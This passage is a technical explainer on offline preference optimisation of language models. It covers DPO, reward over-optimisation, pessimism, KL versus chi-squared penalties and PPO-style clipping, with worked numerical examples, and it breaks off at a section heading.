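# Pessimism and clipping against a reference policy in offline preference optimisation

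## Preference data, the reference policy and over-optimisation

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for tuning a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. In each comparison, a person or another AI system has marked one of two responses to a prompt as better. Developers apply these methods late in training, usually after fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of good answers. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for what is here a language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the model just before preference tuning begins. Tuning starts from it, and the objective penalises moving away from it.

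The penalty is needed because the comparisons cover only a few of the responses a model can produce. If tuning goes too far, the model drifts towards responses for which the data provide little evidence, and its answers get worse while the training objective keeps improving, a problem called over-optimisation. Two remedies recur in the literature, often together. Pessimism judges a policy by a low estimate of its reward where the data leave that reward uncertain, and clipping caps how much a single ratio or reward difference can count.

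### From comparisons to the DPO loss

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual theoretical setup, in which the reference policy generates both responses and an annotator picks between them. If another model generated the responses, the reference policy is a less reliable guide to what the data cover.

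The standard model of the annotator's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and for two responses a and b to the same prompt

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing.

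Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. They then train the policy π, starting from the reference policy π_ref, to maximise

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with both terms taken over responses that π produces. The KL divergence is the average of log z(y), where z(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) is the density ratio: how much more likely the trained model makes a response than the reference does. The regularisation strength β is the price of departure. With a large β the policy stays near the reference, and with a small one it chases reward.

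Rafailov and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a single prompt, some algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r), where

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the sum that makes these probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies coincide, so the best policy is π_r: the reference, reweighted towards high reward. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it runs over every possible response. But the formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

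r(y) = β log z(y) + β log Z,

so any policy corresponds to some reward function for which it would be optimal. The first term is the policy's implicit reward. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula makes log Z cancel, because it is the same for both responses and only the difference counts. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, for a preferred response a and a rejected response b:

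loss = −log σ(β log z(a) − β log z(b)).

The function that turns a density ratio into an implicit reward is the link function, and for DPO it is the logarithm.

Suppose β = 0.1 and, for one pair, the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.20. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios of the model's probabilities to the reference's affect the loss.) Before training, both ratios are 1, the model's predicted chance of the correct label is 50%, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After some training, the model's probabilities are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. Their logarithms differ by 1.10, and multiplying by β gives a reward difference of 0.11. The predicted chance rises to 52.7% and the loss falls to 0.640.

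The predicted probability of this label rises slowly even when the policy changes a lot. For it to reach 90%, z(a)/z(b) would have to be 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion. The loss on the pair has no minimum at any finite ratio, so further training can always lower it.

The loss also depends only on the quotient of the two ratios. Suppose training instead took the preferred response down from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.20 to 0.02. The quotient is then 5 instead of 3, and the loss is 0.616, lower than before, even though the model is now less likely to give the answer the annotator liked. Together the two responses have lost 0.23 of probability to other responses, and this pair carries no information about whether those are any good.

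### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Offline training uses only the comparisons collected before it starts, whereas in online training the model periodically writes new responses for annotators to compare. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites developers who did this weekly. Meta's Llama 2 project began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture as new ones came in.

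The difference between online and offline training matters when the reward model is wrong. Suppose a reward model has learned from its data that longer answers tend to win, and so gives a very high score to a kind of rambling answer that appears in none of the comparisons. Two reward functions that differ only on the rambling answers have the same likelihood, so more passes over the data cannot separate them. In online training, the model would start to ramble, annotators would mark those answers down, and the next fit would correct the score. Offline training collects no new comparisons, so the error stays and the optimiser moves the policy towards rambling answers because they score highly. DPO has the same weakness, even though it has no separate reward model. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that it would need an infinite dataset covering all prompts and responses to be sure of reaching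 the best policy.

Huang and colleagues distinguish over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the kind it was trained on, and this will show up on a held-out test set. Over-optimisation concerns answers the model might give that nobody has yet compared. Held-out comparisons from the same source lack those answers too, so a good held-out score is only weak evidence against over-optimisation.

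The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy has gone beyond its data. It is the average density ratio over the responses that the policy produces. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and there are two candidate policies, P and Q.

| Response | Reference | P | Ratio under P | Q | Ratio under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
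| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Coverage coefficient | 1 | | 1.25 | | 25.25 |

P moves weight between two common responses, and its coverage coefficient is barely above 1, the value for the reference. Q puts half its weight on response C, which makes up about 1% of samples from the reference. Its coefficient is 25, nearly all of it from C. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities, so it is only 1.61 for Q, compared with 0.13 for P. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself, so it follows the coverage coefficient.

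Coverage coefficients matter because they appear in error bounds. For many methods, the number of comparisons that guarantees a good result grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the method might choose. In the example, that is 100, the coefficient of the policy that always answers C. Under a single-policy guarantee, which is much stronger, the number depends only on the coefficient of the policy one wants to match. If P is good enough, the relevant coefficient is 1.25, and the poor coverage of C does no harm. Huang and colleagues point out that, since the reference has a coefficient of 1, a method with such a guarantee never ends up much worse than the model it started from.

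### Over-optimisation as first measured

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation in RLHF before 2022, but measuring it properly takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its score as the true standard, the "gold" reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

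They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score followed

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

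The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then continued to fit the data up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, using win rates in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement-learning objective raised the proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial policy but left the gold score at that distance unchanged, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, and it comes from a single set-up, so it is a reason to doubt KL penalties but does not refute them. They also found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy in KL than best-of-n did for the same gain, and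 concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to coverage: the proxy learned from the starting policy's responses, so it is accurate near them but tracks the gold reward less well as the policy moves away. Independent noise would not explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting harder on the proxy would still raise the expected gold reward, though by less than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors must have some other structure.

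Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the peak depends on the amount of data, though more comparisons helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a law in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. The log M limit follows if the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected reward of any other response is just the average, because the data carry no information about it. So the best a policy can do is pick the top response among those compared, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only like the square root of log n.

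On this account, ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of KL (the natural logarithm of ten), and a policy that moves further is optimising for errors in the reward model. The independence assumption is strong, since real reward models generalise from one response to another. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variance in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments optimised against explicit reward models, so they do not establish how DPO behaves.

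### The principle of pessimism

Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimisation occurs because the comparisons contain too little information or because existing algorithms waste the information they have. A better objective could help only in the second case. A small example shows that both causes can be present at once.

A bandit is a decision problem in which a learner picks one of several options and receives a noisy reward. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the learner has only old records. Option A has 100 trials with an average reward of 0.6, and option B has 4 trials with an average of 0.9. A greedy learner picks B because its average is higher. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a margin from each average, here two standard errors. The standard error of an average over N trials is 1/√N, so the margin is 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B. This leaves 0.4 for A and −0.1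 for B, so the pessimistic learner picks A.

The greedy rule gets much worse with more options. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, describe a bandit with 1,000 options that pay either 0 or 1. The first pays out 99% of the time and has 10,000 recorded trials. The other 999 pay out 1% of the time and have one trial each. Almost certainly, at least one of the bad options paid out on its only trial, which gives it a perfect average, so the greedy learner picks it over the option supported by 10,000 trials. The algorithm is at fault, because the right choice is clear from the records beyond reasonable doubt. One large overestimate is enough to mislead a greedy learner, whereas underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option is not underestimated. A language model has vastly more than 1,000 possible responses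 to a prompt, and most of them are absent from the data.

Pessimism is older than this work, and Buckman and colleagues trace related ideas in robust planning, safe reinforcement learning and learning from logged decisions. In 2020, researchers developed a general theory of it for offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has recorded experience and cannot gather more. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, note that the pessimistic margin is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign flipped. An online learner adds the margin, which in the example gives A 0.8 and B 1.9, so it tries B again. This is sensible when a disappointing result will correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try B to get that result.

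Their main guarantee is that, if every margin covers the error in its estimate, the true reward of the pessimistic choice falls short of the best option's by at most twice the best option's margin. In the bandit case, the chosen option's true reward is at least its lower estimate. This lower estimate is at least as high as the best option's, because the learner chooses the option with the highest lower estimate. The best option's lower estimate is in turn at most two margins below its true reward. The bound does not depend on the other options' margins, which is why it is a single-policy guarantee.

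The same bound shows the drawback of pessimism, because it limits the loss to 0.4 if A is the better option but only to 2.0 if B is, which is too loose to be useful. If B's true reward is 0.9 and A's is 0.6, the pessimist loses 0.3 on every decision and never finds out. This part of the problem does come from the data. Jin and colleagues proved that, for a class of problems with linear structure, no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Buckman and colleagues argue that guarding against the worst case is usually right, because good policies are rare and the data cover most policies poorly, so a high estimate for an unfamiliar policy is more likely to come from chance than from quality. That seems plausible for language models, since most strings of text are bad answers, but it is an argument about typical problems and not a theorem.

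Subtracting the same amount from every option's estimated value leaves the choice unchanged, so pessimism must subtract more where there is less evidence. A penalty on distance from the policy that produced the data does this only crudely. Buckman and colleagues treat such penalties, including KL, as a special case of pessimism with a very rough measure of uncertainty. One drawback is that the penalty does not shrink as evidence accumulates, so at a fixed strength, even unlimited data is not guaranteed to lead to the best policy.

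For preference data, Xiong and colleagues subtract a margin from the fitted reward and prove a guarantee of the same kind. They measure uncertainty relative to a baseline because comparisons only identify differences in reward. Their formula assumes that the reward is linear in known features, but a large language model provides no such features. Counting trials per response is also impractical, because nearly every response occurs once or never. Developers can instead use the density ratio between the trained model and the reference policy, which DPO already computes. If the data was sampled from the reference policy, a response with a ratio of 50 is fifty times rarer in the data than in the trained model's output. The ratio can therefore serve as a proxy for the count, and the strength of the protection depends on how steeply the penalty rises with the ratio.

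## What theory says about the choice of divergence

How steep a penalty needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong reward can do at a given density ratio. The main alternative to the KL penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which for a single prompt is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · average of (z(y) − 1)² over responses from π_ref.

The factor of ½ follows Huang and colleagues' convention. Under the reference policy, z has mean 1 and z² has mean C, the coverage coefficient of π. Expanding the square therefore gives C = 1 + 2χ², so penalising the chi-squared divergence penalises poor coverage.

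### How reward error carries over to a new policy

Suppose a learned reward differs from the true one by e(y), and on responses from the reference this error has a root-mean-square size of ε. Comparisons sampled from the reference can make ε small. What matters after training, though, is the error on responses from the new policy π:

average of |e| under π = average of z·|e| under π_ref ≤ √(average of z²) · √(average of e²) = √C · ε.

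The equality is just a reweighting of the responses. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-square values. Huang and colleagues prove a version for reward differences, since comparisons only provide information about those differences. In their version, one response comes from π and the other from the reference, and the factor is again √(1 + 2χ²). Their full statement has an extra constant, which comes from clipping large reward differences.

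The bound is nearly exact in bad cases. One example is a policy that puts half its probability on one rare response and distributes the rest as the reference policy does, when the learned reward is too high by 1 on the rare response and correct everywhere else.

| Reference probability of the rare response | Root-mean-square error on the reference | KL | Coverage coefficient | Average error under the policy |
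|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 6.2 | 250,000 | 0.5 |

In every row, √C · ε is within 1% of the true error. From each row to the next, the reward model's error on reference responses falls tenfold, but the error under the policy stays the same because the coverage coefficient grows a hundredfold. The KL divergence rises by only 2.3 per row, so a KL of 6 is compatible with a large error under the policy even when the reward model is very accurate on reference responses.

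### Single-policy and all-policy guarantees

The lemma explains why a chi-squared penalty amounts to pessimism. Suppose training maximises the learned reward minus (β/2)·C. For a policy with coverage coefficient C, the learned reward can overstate the gain over the reference by at most √C · ε, while the penalty removes (β/2)·C. The difference is largest at √C = ε/β, so

√C · ε − (β/2)·C ≤ ε²/(2β)

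however far the policy has moved. In the last row of the table, with β = 0.05, the penalty is about 6,250 against an overstatement of 0.5. A KL penalty of the same strength is about 0.31, which is too small to cancel the overstatement.

Now compare the trained policy with some other policy, whose coverage coefficient is C*. The learned reward may understate that policy by √C* · ε, and the penalty counts against it by (β/2)·C*. Adding the three terms gives

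loss ≤ √C* · ε + (β/2)·C* + ε²/(2β).

The trained policy's own coverage no longer appears in the bound, which makes this a single-policy guarantee. The second term is the bias from keeping the policy close to the reference, and the third is the error from over-optimisation. Setting β = ε/√C* balances them, and the total is then 2√C* · ε. Without the penalty, the trained policy's own √C · ε stays in the bound, so the guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the class (an all-policy guarantee). Huang and colleagues extend this argument to chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which modifies the DPO loss and needs no separate reward model.

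Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had shown that pessimism matters in a simpler setting. Their reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, with weights fitted to n comparisons by maximum likelihood. The error in the fitted weights shrinks at a rate of about √(d/n), but only when measured by a distance that depends on the data. If the compared responses always differ in length and never in politeness, the comparisons can be used to estimate the weight on length but not the weight on politeness, and an error in the politeness weight adds nothing to the measured distance.

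A greedy policy can exploit that kind of error. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which its expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic version of the estimator has a loss of only about √(d/n). This is strong evidence against greedy optimisation, but it doesn't test the KL penalty, because the greedy policy has no penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that regularisation during policy training, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT, is one way to introduce pessimism. Huang and colleagues argue, in effect, that KL regularisation is too weak for this purpose.

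Single-policy guarantees also depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Real preferences may be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and then no reward function describes them. A common target in that case is the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of this policy is not enough to learn it. They give two problems in which the reference gives every response at least half the probability that the winner does, yet any algorithm falls short by at least 1/8 on one of the two, however much data it has. This is because showing that a policy is hard to beat requires knowing how it fares against its rivals, including those the data do not cover.

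### The largest density ratio each penalty allows

The penalty in χPO is β times the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The chi-squared part supplies the pessimism. The KL part is needed because, under chi-squared alone, the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and DPO's step of recovering the reward from the policy then fails. Any positive weight on the KL part prevents this, and the choice of weight changes Huang and colleagues' guarantee by at most a small constant factor.

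For either penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

β · φ(z(y)) = r(y) − constant,

where the link function φ(z) is log z for KL and z + log z for the mixture. If rewards range from 0 to R, the values of φ for two responses to the same prompt can differ by at most R/β. The ratios average 1 under the reference, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. Starting from that response, the largest ratio satisfies

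- under KL: log z ≤ R/β, so z ≤ exp(R/β);
- under the mixture: z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β, so z ≤ 1 + R/β, because log z is positive for any ratio above 1.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the ratio is about 22,000 under KL and 11 under the mixture. Halving β raises these limits to about 485 million and 21. No ratio can exceed 1/π_ref(y), so the KL limit has no effect for common responses. Huang and colleagues show that both limits are the right order of magnitude in general. β has to shrink as data accumulate for the policy to approach the best one available. As it shrinks, the largest ratio grows in proportion to 1/β under the mixture but exponentially in 1/β under KL, where an error bound that depends on this ratio soon becomes useless.

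### A worked example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses, here labelled safe, good, bad and filler. For a dataset of n comparisons, the reference policy gives the safe response a probability of 1/2, the good and bad ones 1/(2n) each, and the filler the rest. The learner considers only two reward functions, both of which give the safe response 0.5 and the filler 0. The true function gives the good response 1 and the bad one 0, and the other swaps those two values.

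With n = 10, the dataset contains 20 sampled responses, each with a 90% chance of being safe or filler. The chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears is therefore 12% (0.9 to the 20th power). When that happens, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. The table gives the optimal policies for the wrong reward at β = 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | KL policy | Mixed policy |
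|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.723 |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.937 | 0.259 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.300 | 0.032 | 0.364 |
| Loss against always answering safely | | | 0.200 | 0.468 | 0.136 |

The KL policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so the weights are 0.5 · e⁵ = 74.2 for the safe response, 0.05 · e¹⁰ = 1,101.3 for the bad one and 0.45 for the other two together. Dividing by the total gives the bad response a probability of 0.937. For the mixed policy, the ratio z of each response's probability to its reference probability satisfies z + log z = r/β − c, where c is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives c = 3.18 and ratios of 1.45 for the safe response, 5.17 for the bad one and 0.04 for each of the other two.

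Both policies use the same wrong reward, but the KL policy does much worse than the model it started from and the mixed policy does somewhat better. The KL policy also takes probability away from both responses in the data. The safe response wins most of its comparisons with the filler, yet its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.06. Researchers have also observed that the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses can fall together in DPO training, and Huang and colleagues offer this example as one possible mechanism.

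The example assumes that the learner breaks the tie the wrong way. If it instead chose between the two reward functions by tossing a coin, it would be right half the time, and in those cases the KL policy would put probability 0.937 on the good response. Averaged over the toss, the reward is 0.4998 for the KL policy and 0.492 for the mixed policy, compared with 0.5 for the safe response. The mixed penalty therefore protects against a bad outcome without improving the average one. This protection is still useful if unfamiliar responses are usually bad, as they probably are for language models, but in this example their average reward is the same as that of the safe response.

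### Tuning the penalty and adding data

The value β = 0.1 happens to suit the mixed penalty much better than it suits KL. In the next table, β varies, while n = 10 and the wrong reward stay the same.

| β | Loss of the KL policy | Loss of the mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.135 |
| 0.1 | 0.468 | 0.136 |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.225 |

At high β, KL has a slightly lower loss than the mixture. KL's best loss is 0.165, at a β of about 0.56, and the mixture's is 0.127, at about 0.14. Using the best β for each method shrinks the gap between them from 0.33 to 0.04. The mixture still has a practical advantage because its loss hardly changes for β between 0.1 and 0.2, and a developer with only offline data cannot measure the true loss to find the best β by trial.

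The relative gap widens with more data. The best losses are 0.082 for KL and 0.022 for the mixture at n = 100, and 0.030 and 0.0027 at n = 1,000. The good and bad responses become rarer as n grows, so there is always a fair chance, about 13% for large n, that the data contain neither. The tuned KL loss shrinks at roughly 1/√n. Huang and colleagues describe KL as exponentially slower in this example, but the one-prompt version does not show this when β is tuned.

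Their formal proof adds a second, equally likely prompt, for which the safe response has a small positive reward of log 2/(2 log n) and the other three have none. Here the learned reward is correct, and the difficulty is only that the policy must respond to a small difference. The two prompts need different values of β:

- If β is at most 1/(2 log n), the KL policy over-optimises on the first prompt, and its average loss over both is at least 1/16.
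- If β is larger, the KL policy gives the safe response to the second prompt a probability of at most 2/3. The loss is then at least a constant divided by log n.

No β avoids both problems, so the KL loss can shrink no faster than 1/log n, while χPO is guaranteed a loss of order 1/√n. (DPO with an added imitation term fails on the same construction.) The difference becomes clear only with a lot of data. At n = 1,000,000, the best KL policy still loses about 0.0057 on average over the two prompts when the learned reward is wrong, compared with about 0.00003 for the best mixed policy. Even the KL loss is small, though. The theorem shows that KL regularisation alone cannot match the rate of a pessimistic method in the worst case, but not that a well-tuned KL penalty fails badly on ordinary data.

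### KL with explicit pessimism

In the examples so far, the penalty has been the only source of pessimism. KL regularisation performs well if the learner instead lowers the reward estimate directly where there is little evidence. In the four-response example, a fully pessimistic learner would give each response the lower of its rewards under the two functions, which is 0.5 for the safe response and 0 for the rest. At n = 10 and β = 0.1, the KL policy for this reward gives the safe response a probability of 0.993 and loses 0.003, compared with 0.136 for the mixed policy.

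The guarantee that Jin and colleagues proved for pessimistic choice carries over, with one more term for the KL penalty. If every margin covers the error in its estimate, the trained policy's loss against any other policy is at most

2 · (that policy's average margin) + β · KL(that policy ‖ π_ref).

This guarantee depends only on the comparison policy's margin and divergence, so it too is a single-policy guarantee. KL regularisation does not provide pessimism by itself, but it combines well with a separate source of pessimism.

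Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, obtained a faster rate for this combination. Their algorithm fits a reward by least squares, subtracts a margin, and outputs the usual KL-optimal policy for the reduced reward. The margin on a response depends on how much two candidate reward functions can differ on that response while nearly matching on the data. If every response has its own separate reward, the margin is proportional to 1/√(n · π_ref(y)), which is essentially the standard error given the expected number of times the response appears. Most of the analysis assumes numerical rewards, but they also extend it to comparisons.

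To come within ε of the best possible value (ε is now a target for the loss), the algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as 1/(βε) times a measure of how well the data cover the optimal policy. Earlier results either required the number of samples to grow as 1/ε² or assumed good coverage of every policy. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any algorithm needs must include a factor for coverage of the optimal policy. The upper and lower bounds measure coverage somewhat differently, so a gap remains between them.

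The faster rate comes from measuring success differently. Zhao and colleagues score a policy by its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference, and compare it with the best policy on that score, π*. By the identity behind DPO, the shortfall equals β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is roughly quadratic in the difference between the two policies when they are close. Suppose two responses have equal true rewards and equal probability under the reference, and β = 1. If the learned rewards differ by 0.1, the shortfall is about 0.00125. Reducing that difference tenfold, to 0.01, reduces the shortfall a hundredfold, to about 0.0000125. Since reward error falls as 1/√n, the shortfall falls as 1/n.

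Pessimism reduces the coverage requirement to a single policy, the optimal one. The proof bounds the shortfall by the squared reward error, averaged over some policy that lies between the optimal policy and the trained one. Without pessimism, there is no guarantee that the data cover this intermediate policy well. If the learned reward never exceeds the true reward, moving from the optimal policy towards the trained one shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore no larger under the intermediate policy than under the optimal one.

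More recent work extends the theory to other settings. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves the same kind of rate for the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, again using pessimism and assuming coverage of one policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the KL-regularised score and describes coverage of the optimal policy as necessary and sufficient for learning.

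The drawback of explicit pessimism is that it requires computing a margin. Zhao and colleagues give exact formulas for simple reward classes and point to heuristic approximations for neural networks. Huang and colleagues object that nobody can compute such margins for a large language model while staying faithful to the theory. The proofs do not establish how good a heuristic needs to be, so it remains unclear whether this objection is decisive.

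### Raw reward or reward minus penalty

A result by Zhao and colleagues seems to make pessimism unnecessary for divergences steeper than KL. An f-divergence is the average under the reference of a convex function f(z), where z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. If the second derivative of f stays above a fixed positive number, which makes f strongly convex, then an ordinary least-squares reward with the matching penalty reaches the fast rate without a margin or coverage condition. The chi-squared divergence qualifies because f(z) = ½(z − 1)² has a second derivative of 1. The mixed penalty also qualifies, with a second derivative of 1 + 1/z. KL does not, because the second derivative of f(z) = z log z is 1/z, which approaches zero as z grows.

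Experiments agree with both results, though none involved a language model. On two-option bandits, with 100 trials per setting, the shortfall shrank at close to the predicted 1/n rate under both penalties, and the coverage of the data mattered under KL but not under chi-squared. Results on linear bandits and MNIST handwritten digits were broadly similar, although with enough MNIST data the effect of coverage vanished under KL as well.

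"No coverage condition" does not mean that chi-squared regularisation finds good responses that the data lack. The measure of success is again reward minus penalty, and a steep penalty keeps the best policy on that score close to the reference, where the data are plentiful. Huang and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, judge a policy by its raw reward. The four-response example shows how far the two measures can diverge. For the mixed penalty with n = 10 and the wrong reward, they are:

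| β | Shortfall in reward minus penalty | Loss in raw reward against the safe response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.183 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 0.136 |

As β increases, the policy moves back towards the reference, whose raw loss is 0.200, even though its score on the first measure keeps improving.

The fast rate for KL depends on the same choice of measure. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound grows as the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², so the fast rate applies only when the target ε is below β. A developer who cares about raw reward must also count the loss from the penalty, which is up to β times the KL divergence of the policy to be matched. Keeping that loss within ε requires β to be of order ε or smaller, and the bound is then of order 1/ε², the slow rate. The results on forward KL also return to the slow rate when regularisation is weak.

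The appropriate performance measure depends on the purpose of the penalty. If staying close to the reference has value in itself, for instance because the model has abilities that the comparisons do not test, reward minus penalty is a sensible target, and KL with explicit pessimism has strong theoretical support. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward, raw reward is the better measure. The chi-squared penalty has a single-policy guarantee on raw reward, but KL without a margin does not.

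## What each form of clipping does to the gradient

A clip affects training only when some quantity leaves a fixed interval, whereas a penalty on distance from the reference policy affects it at every density ratio. The clip's effect depends on whether that quantity is a density ratio, a weight multiplying the gradient or a difference between two rewards.

### The clipped surrogate of PPO

The best-known clip belongs to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online algorithm that many developers use for the second stage of classical RLHF. PPO samples a batch of responses, takes several gradient steps on it and then samples another batch. Each response has an advantage A, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. PPO maximises the average of

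min(z · A, clip(z, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. Researchers call this expression a surrogate because it stands in for the true expected reward. In online PPO, z compares the current policy with the one that produced the batch, and an offline version can compare it with the reference policy instead. With ε = 0.2, there are four cases outside the interval:

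| Ratio z | Advantage A | z · A | clip(z) · A | Surrogate | Slope in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The gradient vanishes once the policy has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. With ε = 0.5, this happens when a good response has become 1.5 times as likely or a bad one half as likely. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the full gradient remains. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the general rule that the gradient passes for ratios below 1 + ε when the advantage is positive and above 1 − ε when it is negative.

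Taking the minimum preserves the corrections. Without it, the slope would be zero in all four rows, and the gradient would not raise the probability of a good response that had accidentally halved in probability. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried the clip without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

The minimum also sets no limit on the gradient when the ratio of a bad response rises. For a response with an advantage of −1, a ratio of 50 gives a surrogate of −50, and the gradient with respect to its log probability is fifty times as large as at a ratio of 1. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) adds an upper limit on the ratio. This stabilises training, but it also removes the gradient above the new limit, where the policy is most wrong. As a compromise for language models, *Klear-Reasoner*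 keeps a gradient of limited size for responses outside the interval.

### Two meanings of "pessimistic"

*Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (Markowitz and Staley, 2023) explains that researchers call PPO's surrogate pessimistic because it is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, z · A. Pessimism can also mean using a low estimate of an uncertain reward, but PPO's lower bound is not pessimistic in that sense because it takes the estimate of A as given.

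In the earlier bandit example, the pessimistic learner chose the option with 100 trials and an average of 0.6 over the one with 4 trials and an average of 0.9. If the reference policy earns 0.5 on average, the estimated advantages are 0.1 and 0.4. The surrogate therefore pushes four times as hard towards the option with 4 trials, and the upper limit is 1.2 for both.

Markowitz and Staley used PPO's kind of pessimism to encourage exploration, which offline pessimism is meant to discourage. They changed the objective so that the policy takes smaller steps towards actions with positive advantages and larger steps away from those with negative ones. On simulated robot tasks, policies trained this way stayed more random and learned better than those trained with PPO.

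PPO's clip does not keep every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If it did, even a badly wrong reward could do little harm, because the ratios average 1 under the reference and the coverage coefficient would therefore be at most 1.04.

### Why a clip does not pull the policy back

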